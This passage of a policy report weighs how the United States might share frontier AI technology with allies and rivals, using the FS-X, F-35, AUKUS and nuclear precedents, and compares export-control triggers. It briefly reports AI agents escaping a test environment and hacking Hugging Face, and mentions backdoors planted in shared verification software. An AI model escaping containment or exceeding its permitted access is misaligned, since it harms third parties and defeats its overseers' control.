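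The Air Force eventually released more than 90 per cent of the F-16 documents, some of them edited. According to GAO's 1990 report *U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment*, the Air Force would withhold some source code for the aircraft's electronics and all of it for the digital flight controls. Aircraft like the FS-X are designed to be unstable so that they can turn quickly, and they can't fly safely unless software constantly corrects their movements. The F-16's flight control software was the most advanced of its kind and also had uses in airliners.

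Washington offered to have Lockheed write the FS-X's flight-control software in the United States, with minimal Japanese participation. Japan chose to write its own. American officials considered the software the only serious technical obstacle to the first flight and offered to try it out on Air Force test aircraft, but Japanese officials reportedly said they didn't need help. The FS-X first flew in October 1995, about two years late, and entered service in 2000 as the F-2. The American refusal may have caused some of that delay, but the political dispute also took time, and Japan had trouble with the radar.

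The refusal also weakened the American claim to the resulting technology. Under the agreements, Japan had to give the United States, free of charge, any technology it derived from American data, but could charge for technology that was essentially its own. In December 1993 it asked to have twelve items, including the flight-control software, classified as essentially its own. An AI developer that withholds a training method from an ally runs the same risk, since the ally may take longer to find its own method but will then owe the developer nothing.

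American officials thought the most valuable thing Japanese engineers learned was systems integration, or getting all of an aircraft's parts to work together. They described it as an art learned only through costly trial and error. Mitsubishi got this experience because it led the project. The Defense Department objected that GAO made the American contribution look too large. GAO answered that it hadn't tried to measure the contribution, but that several experts thought Japan would otherwise have needed considerable time and money to acquire the same technology. American officials also believed that Japan was gaining more that was commercially useful from Boeing's 777 airliner, since about 200 Japanese engineers had worked on it in Boeing's design offices for about two years.

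The United States seems to have received much less useful technology than it gave. American companies won more than $1 billion in contracts, and the US government and Lockheed received thousands of technical documents. Lockheed also learned Mitsubishi's method of bonding a composite wing into a single structure under heat and pressure, because it had to build eight left wings that way. But it did not yet have enough information to use the method on other aircraft. The Defense Department had passed on very little of the Japanese data to industry, and some American engineers were sceptical of anything invented abroad. The United States lacked a clear goal for Japanese technology and users committed to it, both of which a receiver needs according to the Bucy Report.

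The two sides also struggled to establish who had invented what. In February 1993 the United States accepted that a radar-absorbing material was Japan's own work, mainly because the Defense Department knew of no American exports of such material. GAO then found two export licences for it at the Commerce Department. Partners in an AI project would find this even harder, since a training method can come from dozens of conversations that nobody licensed or wrote down.

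### What partners bought on the F-35

The United States kept the lead on the F-35 fighter, and Lockheed Martin did the integration. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003) describes how eight allies joined at three levels, depending on how much they paid. Britain, the only Level I partner, committed just over $2 billion to the development phase. It got ten posts in the programme office and helped set the aircraft's requirements. Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million for Level II. Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Canada joined at Level III for $125 million to $175 million each, partly in kind. Each Level III partner had one person in the office and no direct vote on requirements.

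Payment affected a partner's influence more than its access to information. Partner staff at every level could read most of the unclassified database, which held most programme documents. Some information went only to Americans or to members of particular design teams, and a country with ten staff could join more teams than a country with one. Partners would receive their aircraft before foreign customers who bought later without joining.

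Companies from partner countries had to compete for work instead of receiving a share in proportion to what their country paid. The Defense Department expected this to keep costs down, but the partners wanted contracts in return for their money. Lockheed promised predetermined work to at least one foreign contractor, and officials defended such promises as necessary for political support in some countries.

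Export licensing was a heavy burden. The early phase required more than 400 authorisations, and officials expected the next to require over 1,000. The State Department therefore issued an umbrella authorisation that let American suppliers share certain unclassified data with more than 200 partner companies. It approved the first agreement of this kind in four working days. The authorisation left out sensitive areas such as stealth, radar and propulsion, and GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter*, a follow-up report from March 2006, found that companies had made limited use of it.

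The follow-up report also found that, because allies had joined while the aircraft was still being designed, officials had to decide case by case what to release. Some had already admitted in 2003 that the programme's goals influenced these decisions, although disclosure policy should have set limits for the programme. An AI project would put officials under the same pressure more often, because new training methods appear much faster than new aircraft parts.

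### A proposal for an allied AI project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (published online in July 2025), suggests applying the F-35 model to AI. The United States, democratic allies and leading companies would jointly pay for a very large data centre and train frontier models there. They would start with a pilot and build a bigger cluster each time the last one succeeded. Later, chip makers could sell their best chips to the project first, or only to the project, so that most of the largest training runs took place there.

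People often call such a plan a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Belfield accepts part of the comparison. European states founded CERN because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one university or small country, and they could decide on each new machine separately. But CERN does science with little military use, so it can include rival states and make decisions on scientific grounds. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Because frontier AI has direct security uses and the risk of espionage is very high, Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

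Belfield uses the F-35's tiers as an analogy and doesn't assign AI benefits to each tier. The proposal does distinguish several kinds of participant:

| Participant | Say in decisions | What it would receive |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Makes the final decisions | First and fullest access to the models |
| Allied governments | Agree terms before joining, are then informed or consulted, and can withdraw | Hosted access for users in their countries |
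| Licensed companies or agencies in allied countries | None of their own | Possibly the weights, under monitoring, to adapt and offer to local users |
| Partner companies | Agree terms before joining, are then informed or consulted, and can withdraw | A share of the profits, and older chips once the project has finished with them |
| Rival states | None | Perhaps edited safety results, as reassurance |

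Even with these benefits, an ally would learn how to train a frontier model only if its engineers worked on the training runs, and the proposal's security measures make this doubtful. The data centres would be in the United States, under American security. Belfield notes that many secure government facilities employ only citizens, and sometimes only people born in the country. If the project adopted such a rule, allies would help pay for it without learning how to train the models. Belfield also recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

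Money alone would give allies a weak claim to more. Partners' cash covered 13.7 per cent of the cost of the F-35's development phase. If allies supplied that share of a joint AI cluster, the United States would have about 1.16 times as much computing power to train with (100 units instead of 86.3). If methods improve tenfold a year, as assumed earlier, the extra computing power is worth 12 × log₁₀(1.16) months of progress, or a little over three weeks. Even if allies paid for half the cluster, they would advance the leader by only about three and a half months, while full access to the leader's methods could be worth eight months to an ally that far behind.

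Allies have more leverage through products the United States can't easily buy elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML makes essential chip-making machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the best chips. Belfield suggests that allies could threaten to start their own project with these resources, but considers this a poor second choice for them, partly because the East Asian allies depend on American military protection.

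Belfield expected the largest clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and compared this with $400 billion for the F-35's initial research and development. But GAO put the development phase at about $33 billion, and $400 billion is closer to the cost of developing and buying the whole fleet. The F-35 is therefore a weak precedent for allies sharing development costs this large. The proposal also assumes that progress depends mostly on computing power. Belfield acknowledges that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for it, and recent estimates of how fast training methods are improving suggest this has begun to happen.

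### AUKUS and other joint work

Australia, Britain and the United States already have a framework for developing military AI together, the AUKUS partnership, which they announced in 2021. Pillar I covers nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI.

In April 2023 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States flew drones with shared AI at an airfield in England. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) describes this as the first use of jointly developed AI on the partners' autonomous reconnaissance systems. The teams retrained models in flight and exchanged models between the three countries' aircraft. The department's *Capability achievements* reports that in July 2025 an Australian patrol aircraft used the three countries' jointly developed algorithms to find submarines in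 data from sonobuoys (floating listening devices).

Most of the other AI work the partners have made public consists of joint trials. At exercises in Australia in 2025 and Britain in 2026, they tested whether their drones and other autonomous systems could work together and share data. These trials, and the small specialised models used in them, would teach a partner little about training a frontier model. The public record is incomplete, however. David Nockels, who runs Pillar II for Australia, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026) that much of the work is classified.

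In April 2026 the British parliamentary Defence Committee's *AUKUS* (2026) found that progress on Pillar II had stalled. A month later the three governments announced Pillar II's first "signature project", which will equip underwater drones with sensors, weapons and other payloads from 2027. Nockels explained that each country will first develop its own payloads, which the others can buy and fit to their drones. Joint development comes in later stages. Payloads suit separate development because the partners need to agree only on how each one connects to the drone.

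AUKUS has done more to remove licensing. Under a State Department rule in the Federal Register (2024), approved organisations in the three countries can exchange military items and services without a licence, unless the technology is on an excluded list. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the final version, in force since 30 December 2025, explicitly allows British and Australian government departments to count as approved users. By June 2026, about 620 Australian organisations had registered and had exported more than $460 million of goods, technology and services without licences.

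The rule therefore permits much of the teaching about weapons that American arms law would otherwise restrict. It changes little for general-purpose AI, because training methods seldom need a licence. If the United States put those methods on a control list, a similar exemption would become valuable. For now, Nockels names security clearances, staff mobility and cybersecurity standards as barriers. Data is another barrier. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* warns that partners may share it unevenly, which could make their systems behave differently in the same conditions.

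Membership of AUKUS hasn't secured Australia early use of frontier models. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* notes that no Australian organisations were in the first group with access to Claude Mythos Preview.

Civilian projects come closer to joint training of a large model, though well behind the frontier. In February 2025, twenty European universities, companies and computing centres began OpenEuroLLM, which aims to train open models in European languages. It has EU support and a budget of €37.4 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs. Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre coordinates with institutions across Latin America, started from an open-weight model made by the American company Meta. Its partners could contribute regional data and learn to adapt a model, but they did not build one from scratch.

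### Can partners divide the work?

Some AI work can be divided much like work on a fighter jet. The jet's parts meet at defined points, so one company can build a wing without seeing the flight-control code.

| What the partner contributes | What it has to see | What it could learn about building AI |
|---|---|---|
| Land, electricity and buildings | Power needs and timetable | Roughly how large the training runs are |
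| Text or scientific data | The format required, perhaps some test results | Which kinds of data the leader wants |
| Training environments | Samples of the model's attempts, and its scores | What the model finds difficult |
| Safety tests | The model's answers | How well the safeguards work |
| Adapting the finished model to local needs | The weights, or a service for training them remotely | Some post-training methods |
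| Staff for the main training run | Code, data, test records and saved weights | Most of the recipe, and how to rescue a failing run |

Partners can't keep their contributions separate in the main training run. If one batch of training examples contains data from partners A and B, the new weights are θ′ = θ − η(g_A + g_B), where θ is the old weights, g_A and g_B are the corrections from each partner's data, and η sets the size of the step. The next corrections depend on θ′, which already reflects both partners' data. After millions of steps, nobody can subtract B's contribution, so a partner that leaves can't take its part back as it could with an aircraft wing.

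In July 2025, the Allen Institute for AI introduced FlexOlmo, a model that partly solves the problem of training jointly without sharing data. Each data owner starts from the same public model and trains an extra module on its own data, and the developers then combine the modules. An owner can later withdraw its module. But every owner needs a copy of the starting model, which in a frontier project would be the asset most worth protecting. FlexOlmo was also far smaller than a frontier model.

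Partners could instead keep their data and chips at home and exchange only updates to a shared model. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. This method keeps each partner's data private from the others, but every site usually holds a full copy of the weights. Splitting the model between countries would avoid this, but would require sending a huge volume of intermediate results between them throughout the run.

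Belfield also describes chips that would start a large training run only after every partner had approved it with a cryptographic signature. This would give allies a veto without revealing how the model is trained, but it wouldn't stop someone from copying the weights afterwards. When the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, it could refuse to deliver the aircraft. Expelling a partner from a joint AI project would not remove any copy of the weights that partner already held.

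A leader that wants to protect its lead could therefore run the main training itself and take data, tests and electricity from its partners. But an ally gets little from such a deal beyond access to the model, which it might obtain more cheaply as a customer, so it would have good reason to ask for more. On the FS-X, Mitsubishi got the Air Force to reconsider about 250 documents it had withheld, and the Air Force again refused to release about 200 of them. Mitsubishi then asked for 24 of those and, in 16 cases, got all or part of what it wanted, or a substitute. It later asked again for some of the rest.

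## Safety research shared between rivals

Some people who would keep China out of a joint AI project still want to cooperate with China on safety. Belfield, for example, suggests that an allied project could exchange information with adversaries and perhaps accept inspections, as countries do under arms-control treaties. The United States and China each have reason to hope that the other's AI doesn't cause a disaster, but neither wants to help the other build stronger AI. Whether they can share safety work without giving that help depends largely on which work they choose.

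### Two nuclear precedents

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this was possible. Both countries clearly gained if no rogue officer could start a war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

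More complicated safety devices are harder to share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study of such cases by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that sharing complex technology takes close technical cooperation. That cooperation risks exposing each side's secrets, so it requires much more trust. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before, while a lack of earlier contact impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that better locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall danger.

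A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how to check the size of an explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each therefore let the other's scientists measure one of its tests, in Nevada and in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Americans favoured a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed through the rock showed how large the explosion was. The visitors could measure this without learning how the bomb worked. The treaty came into force in 1990.

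### Safety methods that add capability

Some AI safety methods also make a model more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Its training minimises −log σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the scores of the preferred answer and the other answer, and σ turns the difference into the probability that people prefer A. That probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.95 when A leads by three points. Finally, the developer trains the original model to write answers that score well.

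Training a model on which answers people prefer makes it safer if they choose a refusal over a recipe for poison, and the same procedure makes it a better programmer if they choose working code over broken code. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained partly in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

RAND describes two less direct ways that safety work can add capability. A developer could turn a test of hacking ability into training material for hacking. Research into how models work internally has also inspired more efficient designs in a few cases, and these are especially useful to Chinese developers, who are short of advanced chips.

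The risk of sharing a method also depends on its age. Developers everywhere have used RLHF for years, so an American who explained the basic procedure to a Chinese laboratory today would give away almost nothing. Sharing the newest ways of rewarding a model, and the data behind them, could still shorten a developer's lead by months.

### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which cooperating on safety could hurt a country:

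- The work could advance the global frontier, so that everyone gets more capable AI, including dangerous abilities.
- It could help the rival's AI more than the country's own.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. A study of how AI might attack a power grid, for instance, may require details of the grid.
- It could give the rival an opening to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

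They then rate these risks for four areas of work. Verification covers ways of checking claims about an AI system or the resources behind it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations are methods of testing models.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
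|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols get the lowest risk ratings because the participants mostly write down what they all know, and nobody needs access to the other side's systems. Countries can still shape standards to their own advantage. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over domestic ones, and China has used this to hold foreign companies to standards that Chinese companies had largely pushed through. Bucknall and colleagues consider such cases exceptional.

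Parties to a verification scheme can agree beforehand what a check will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Verification is riskier if the method depends on the details of a chip, or if inspectors in a data centre can see its security systems. A rival that helps write the checking software could also hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Developing the software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws would make this harder.

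Shared infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for almost anything. A cluster bought for safety experiments could also train a harmful model, though the other partners might notice. Connecting the cluster to existing national systems may mean disclosing how those systems work. General testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, mostly avoids this problem.

Sharing evaluation methods can help a rival make its models more capable, because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Tests of a model's weapons knowledge or hacking ability also contain specialist knowledge that a government may want to keep secret, whereas tests for bias or false statements don't. Joint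 testing adds another risk if it gives a rival privileged access to the model.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Their risk ratings are judgements, which they don't weigh against the benefits of cooperating. The four areas they cover also leave out new methods for training safer models, where safety and capability overlap most. The low ratings therefore can't justify sharing safety research in general.

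### Measuring a training run

The paper's examples of work unlikely to advance capabilities include measuring the computing power used in training. An American and a Chinese institute might, for instance, compare ways of checking that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned American rule on model weights.

The simplest check multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and by the length of the run. At 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second each, 10,000 H100s could perform at most 5.1 × 10^25 operations in sixty days. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the dates can confirm that the run stayed below the threshold without learning anything about the model. (The institutes would have to agree on what to count, because the same chip does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers.)

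With 20,000 chips the ceiling rises to 1.03 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Real runs never reach peak speed, and at 40 per cent of peak these chips would perform only 4.1 × 10^25 operations. But the developer could prove this only by showing how fully it uses its chips, and a rival could then infer how good its training code is.

Other checks reveal more about how a model was trained. Inspectors could make the usual estimate of training compute from active parameters and training tokens, but both numbers are part of the training recipe. They could also repeat a short stretch of training from a saved copy of the weights and compare the results. This would be hard to fake, but whoever repeats the training needs the weights, data and code. Belfield suggests cryptographic methods that can prove a claim without revealing the information behind it, but researchers have only begun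 to develop these for large models.

The institutes could compare all these methods on a small, openly published model, running on ordinary rented chips. This wouldn't improve anyone's AI, because counting operations doesn't change a model, and neither side would learn training methods that weren't already public. The American side wouldn't need an export licence if the institutes exchanged only published code and methods.

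The risk of exposing secrets would return if the institutes moved on to meters built into chips, because American law controls the technology for designing advanced chips. A rival could also study a check to defeat it, so the institutes should assume, as designers of encryption do, that cheats will know exactly how it works. Conversation is harder to control than code because, if a Chinese engineer asks why an American run reached 40 per cent of peak speed when others reach 30, an honest answer would teach the engineer something about training. The American institute could reduce this risk by sending people who have never trained a frontier model.

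### What the United States and China have done

Scientists have cooperated more than governments. Chinese and American academics write safety papers together, and in April 2025 researchers from both countries met in Singapore to agree on what most needs study. That meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). More than a hundred people from 13 countries attended a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. A Chinese state think tank and the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes also took part, but the paper lists nobody from the American institute, CAISI.

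The 2026 document compares safety research to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete but share safety information. It names certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas of mutual interest, citing Bucknall and colleagues. This somewhat overstates the case for evaluations, which their paper rated as a harder area. The paper isn't independent support either, since Bucknall and several co-authors also contributed to the consensus.

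Officials from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a new AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, but The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that they didn't formalise it then. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.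 ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.)

In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said he opposed "globalist" regulation. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent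 says* (2026).

Neither government has announced an exchange of technical methods. The incident channel is a protocol, so it belongs to the area with the lowest risk ratings, and the United States may learn from it. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting. Exchanging testing practices is riskier, and the added risk depends on whether the officials discuss tests for false statements or tests for hacking.

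### Does a safer rival become a stronger one?

RAND's main worry is that sharing safety methods ("seatbelts and brakes") could help Chinese organisations move faster with AI. More reliable AI is more useful to an army, and a Chinese commander might trust a slightly safer system that still fails in a crisis. RAND accepts that China's researchers would probably find most of the same methods eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress speeds up. It therefore favours sharing work on non-technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting.

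Critics can also object that joint work gives partners respectability they haven't earned. In May 2026, people from Anthropic and Alibaba contributed to the Singapore document. A month later, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling its model. A company accused of taking a competitor's work can cite such a document as proof that it develops AI responsibly. But excluding every accused company would exclude many of the Chinese developers whose accidents the United States has most reason to fear.

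The case for sharing safety research with rivals rests on the risk of accidents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligent AI, and that even research done by one country alone could make every country's practices safer. If the United States withholds a method for containing AI agents, Chinese developers will still build the agents and may contain them badly. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of losing control as high if the United States races for dominance. Anyone who agrees should be willing to accept some leakage of methods in return for better safety in China.

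A well-planned exchange shouldn't leak much. Suppose Chinese engineers learned a training method two months before they would have found it themselves, and the method accounted for a tenth of the leader's progress in those two months. If methods improve tenfold a year, as assumed earlier, the leak would multiply their effective computing power by 10^(0.2/12), a gain of about 4 per cent that lasts two months. A careless exchange that gave away a whole recipe would do far more damage.

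*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who say that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China can presumably learn the same about the United States.

There is a good case for starting work on verification early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the two countries begin by monitoring AI developments and sharing relevant information, and that they develop verification methods before they need them for a treaty. The test-ban treaty took sixteen years to come into force, partly because the two sides disagreed about measurement, and AI could change far more in sixteen years than nuclear weapons did.

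The argument about losing control doesn't fully answer RAND, because the United States could want China's AI to stay under control and still not want it to become more useful to China's army. The argument is more convincing for information that prevents accidents without improving models. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI could, for example, tell Chinese developers how the agents got out of their test environment, so the developers could close similar gaps, without revealing how it had trained the agents.

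## Policy options compared

The effect of an export rule depends largely on its trigger, the fact that makes a licence necessary. A rule that required a licence for all technical exchange with China would block even a warning about how AI agents had escaped from a test, while a rule that covered only finished products would let a whole training recipe through. The trigger could be the model's stage of development, the activity, the model's measured capability, the recipient, or the recipient's security.

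To compare these triggers, suppose a leading American developer offers four deals to the partner from the earlier calculations, a company in an allied country. The partner is eight months behind in know-how and has a tenth of the leader's chips. If methods improve tenfold a year, its effective computing power is 2.2 per cent of the leader's.

- Hosted access to a released model leaves that figure about where it is, as long as the partner doesn't distill the model.
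- A month's test before release raises it to 2.3 per cent at most, and only if researchers use the model as well as testers.
- A year's exchange of engineers could raise it to 10 per cent while it lasts. If the engineers then keep their company six months behind instead of eight, it settles at 3.2 per cent.
- A joint training run could also raise it to 10 per cent. The partner would gain experience of running a large training job, and perhaps a copy of the weights.

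### Stage of development

A stage rule would require a licence to share anything connected with an unreleased model. It would be simple to apply, since a developer knows what it has released. But it would cover pre-release testing, even though the partner learns little from it. It also wouldn't cover the methods used to make a released model, which release doesn't make public, so a developer could release a model and then teach the partner how to make it without a licence. The rule would also give developers a reason to release models early.

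Most American proposals that cover unreleased models address accidents and misuse rather than foreign partners. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a legislative outline that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November 2026. The legislation would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would apply earliest in a model's development. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could also make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow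 or what goes into developing them. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. If training methods became ten times as efficient each year, they would be about 32 times as efficient by then.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so it would cover finished models but not their development. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The original July version would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

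Other bills are narrower or much broader. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing models before deployment (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the development of superintelligent AI.

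None of these proposals is known to contain a rule on foreign partners. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency as the SAFE AI Act's main requirements. The act might affect a joint training run, because a limit on what goes into a model would apply no matter who supplied it. A law on deployment would not cover an exchange of engineers, which involves no deployment.

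Any of these bills would be hard to enact. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Even a law that passed could be weak in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises one proposal for mandatory testing because developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish the tests on time.

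### Activity

An activity rule would follow the Bucy Report by requiring a licence for sustained teaching and joint development, but not for ordinary use. In AI, it might cover seconding engineers, opening a private code repository to a partner and training a model together.

China has proposed partly similar controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes a draft of 16 October that would add 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to the country's export catalogue, banning the export of 14 and requiring licences for 26. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register a deal before they sell or license one of these technologies abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner. This also applies to deals already under way. These triggers suit a sale like that of Manus to Meta better than an exchange of engineers, who can teach a partner for a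 year without selling or licensing anything. The commerce ministry may add further triggers.

Registration could be useful in the United States too. Companies don't need a licence to share unlisted technology, so BIS has little way of knowing how many of them train models with foreign partners or what they share. A duty to report such projects before they start would cost far less than licensing them, and would show whether the problem is big enough to need stricter controls. In ChinaTalk's view, Beijing is using registration to collect data before it decides what to license.

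An activity rule also has gaps. It wouldn't stop theft or distillation, and the partner could avoid it by hiring one of the developer's engineers instead of arranging an exchange. Its scope could also expand, as that of the Pentagon's list of critical technologies did, and end up including technical support for ordinary customers. A minimum size, such as a month of joint work on unpublished training methods, would help. BIS would also have to stop licensing people one at a time, since an exchange of forty engineers would otherwise require forty applications. The umbrella authorisation for the F-35 is a better model.

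### Measured capability

A capability rule would control models that pass a published test, together with the technology required to develop them. BIS could write one without a new law, through the temporary 0Y521 series it used in 2020 for software that analyses satellite images. BIS publishes entries in this series without first asking for comments. An entry normally requires a licence for every country except Canada and lasts for one year. BIS can extend it twice if the United States has proposed the same control to the relevant international group.

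This option would close the main gap in current law, since a training recipe could then count as "required" technology. It would also be public, unlike the June order against Anthropic, which never appeared in the Federal Register (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) warns that a series of such decisions can come to work like a rule before anyone has debated it. However, BIS might not control the drafting. BIS announced that the November chip rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, as quoted by WilmerHale.

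If the entry covered models that complete the British institute's 32-step simulated attack in more than half of their attempts, the two strongest closed models would have qualified on the July results and Kimi K3 would not. But each model made only ten attempts, which is too few for a legal test. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would succeed six or more times out of ten in about one trial in six. With a hundred attempts, it would pass the halfway mark in only about one trial in sixty. More attempts needn't be expensive, since Woodward and Rogoyski report that a full attempt at a similar exercise cost about £65 in tests that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in March.

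Nobody can run a hacking test on a model that doesn't exist yet, so a partner's engineers might learn a method months before the test could trigger controls. The test would also miss methods that mainly improve a model's ability in mathematics or AI research.

Training compute is easier to measure in advance. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that in 2025 BIS considered it a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. The threshold was 10^26 operations, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. If methods improve tenfold a year, a developer could match a 10^26 model with 10^25 operations a year later. The rule would then miss capable new models while still covering old ones that no longer matter. The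 2025 rule exempted models behind the best open-weight one, which helped avoid covering outdated models but not missing capable new ones.

### The recipient and its security

A recipient-based rule restricts deals according to who the partner is and where its owners are. This is the most familiar kind of rule, and November's chip rule relies on it heavily. Because the partner in the example is an ally, a recipient-based rule would allow all four deals. If the partner were Chinese, the rule would restrict all four, including the test.

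Nationality is a rough measure of risk. Holland & Knight report that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" under the November rule and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Nationality can also understate risk. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes allegations that traders have used Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets for chips bound for China, and an ally's engineers can change jobs, as Microsoft's did in Beijing.

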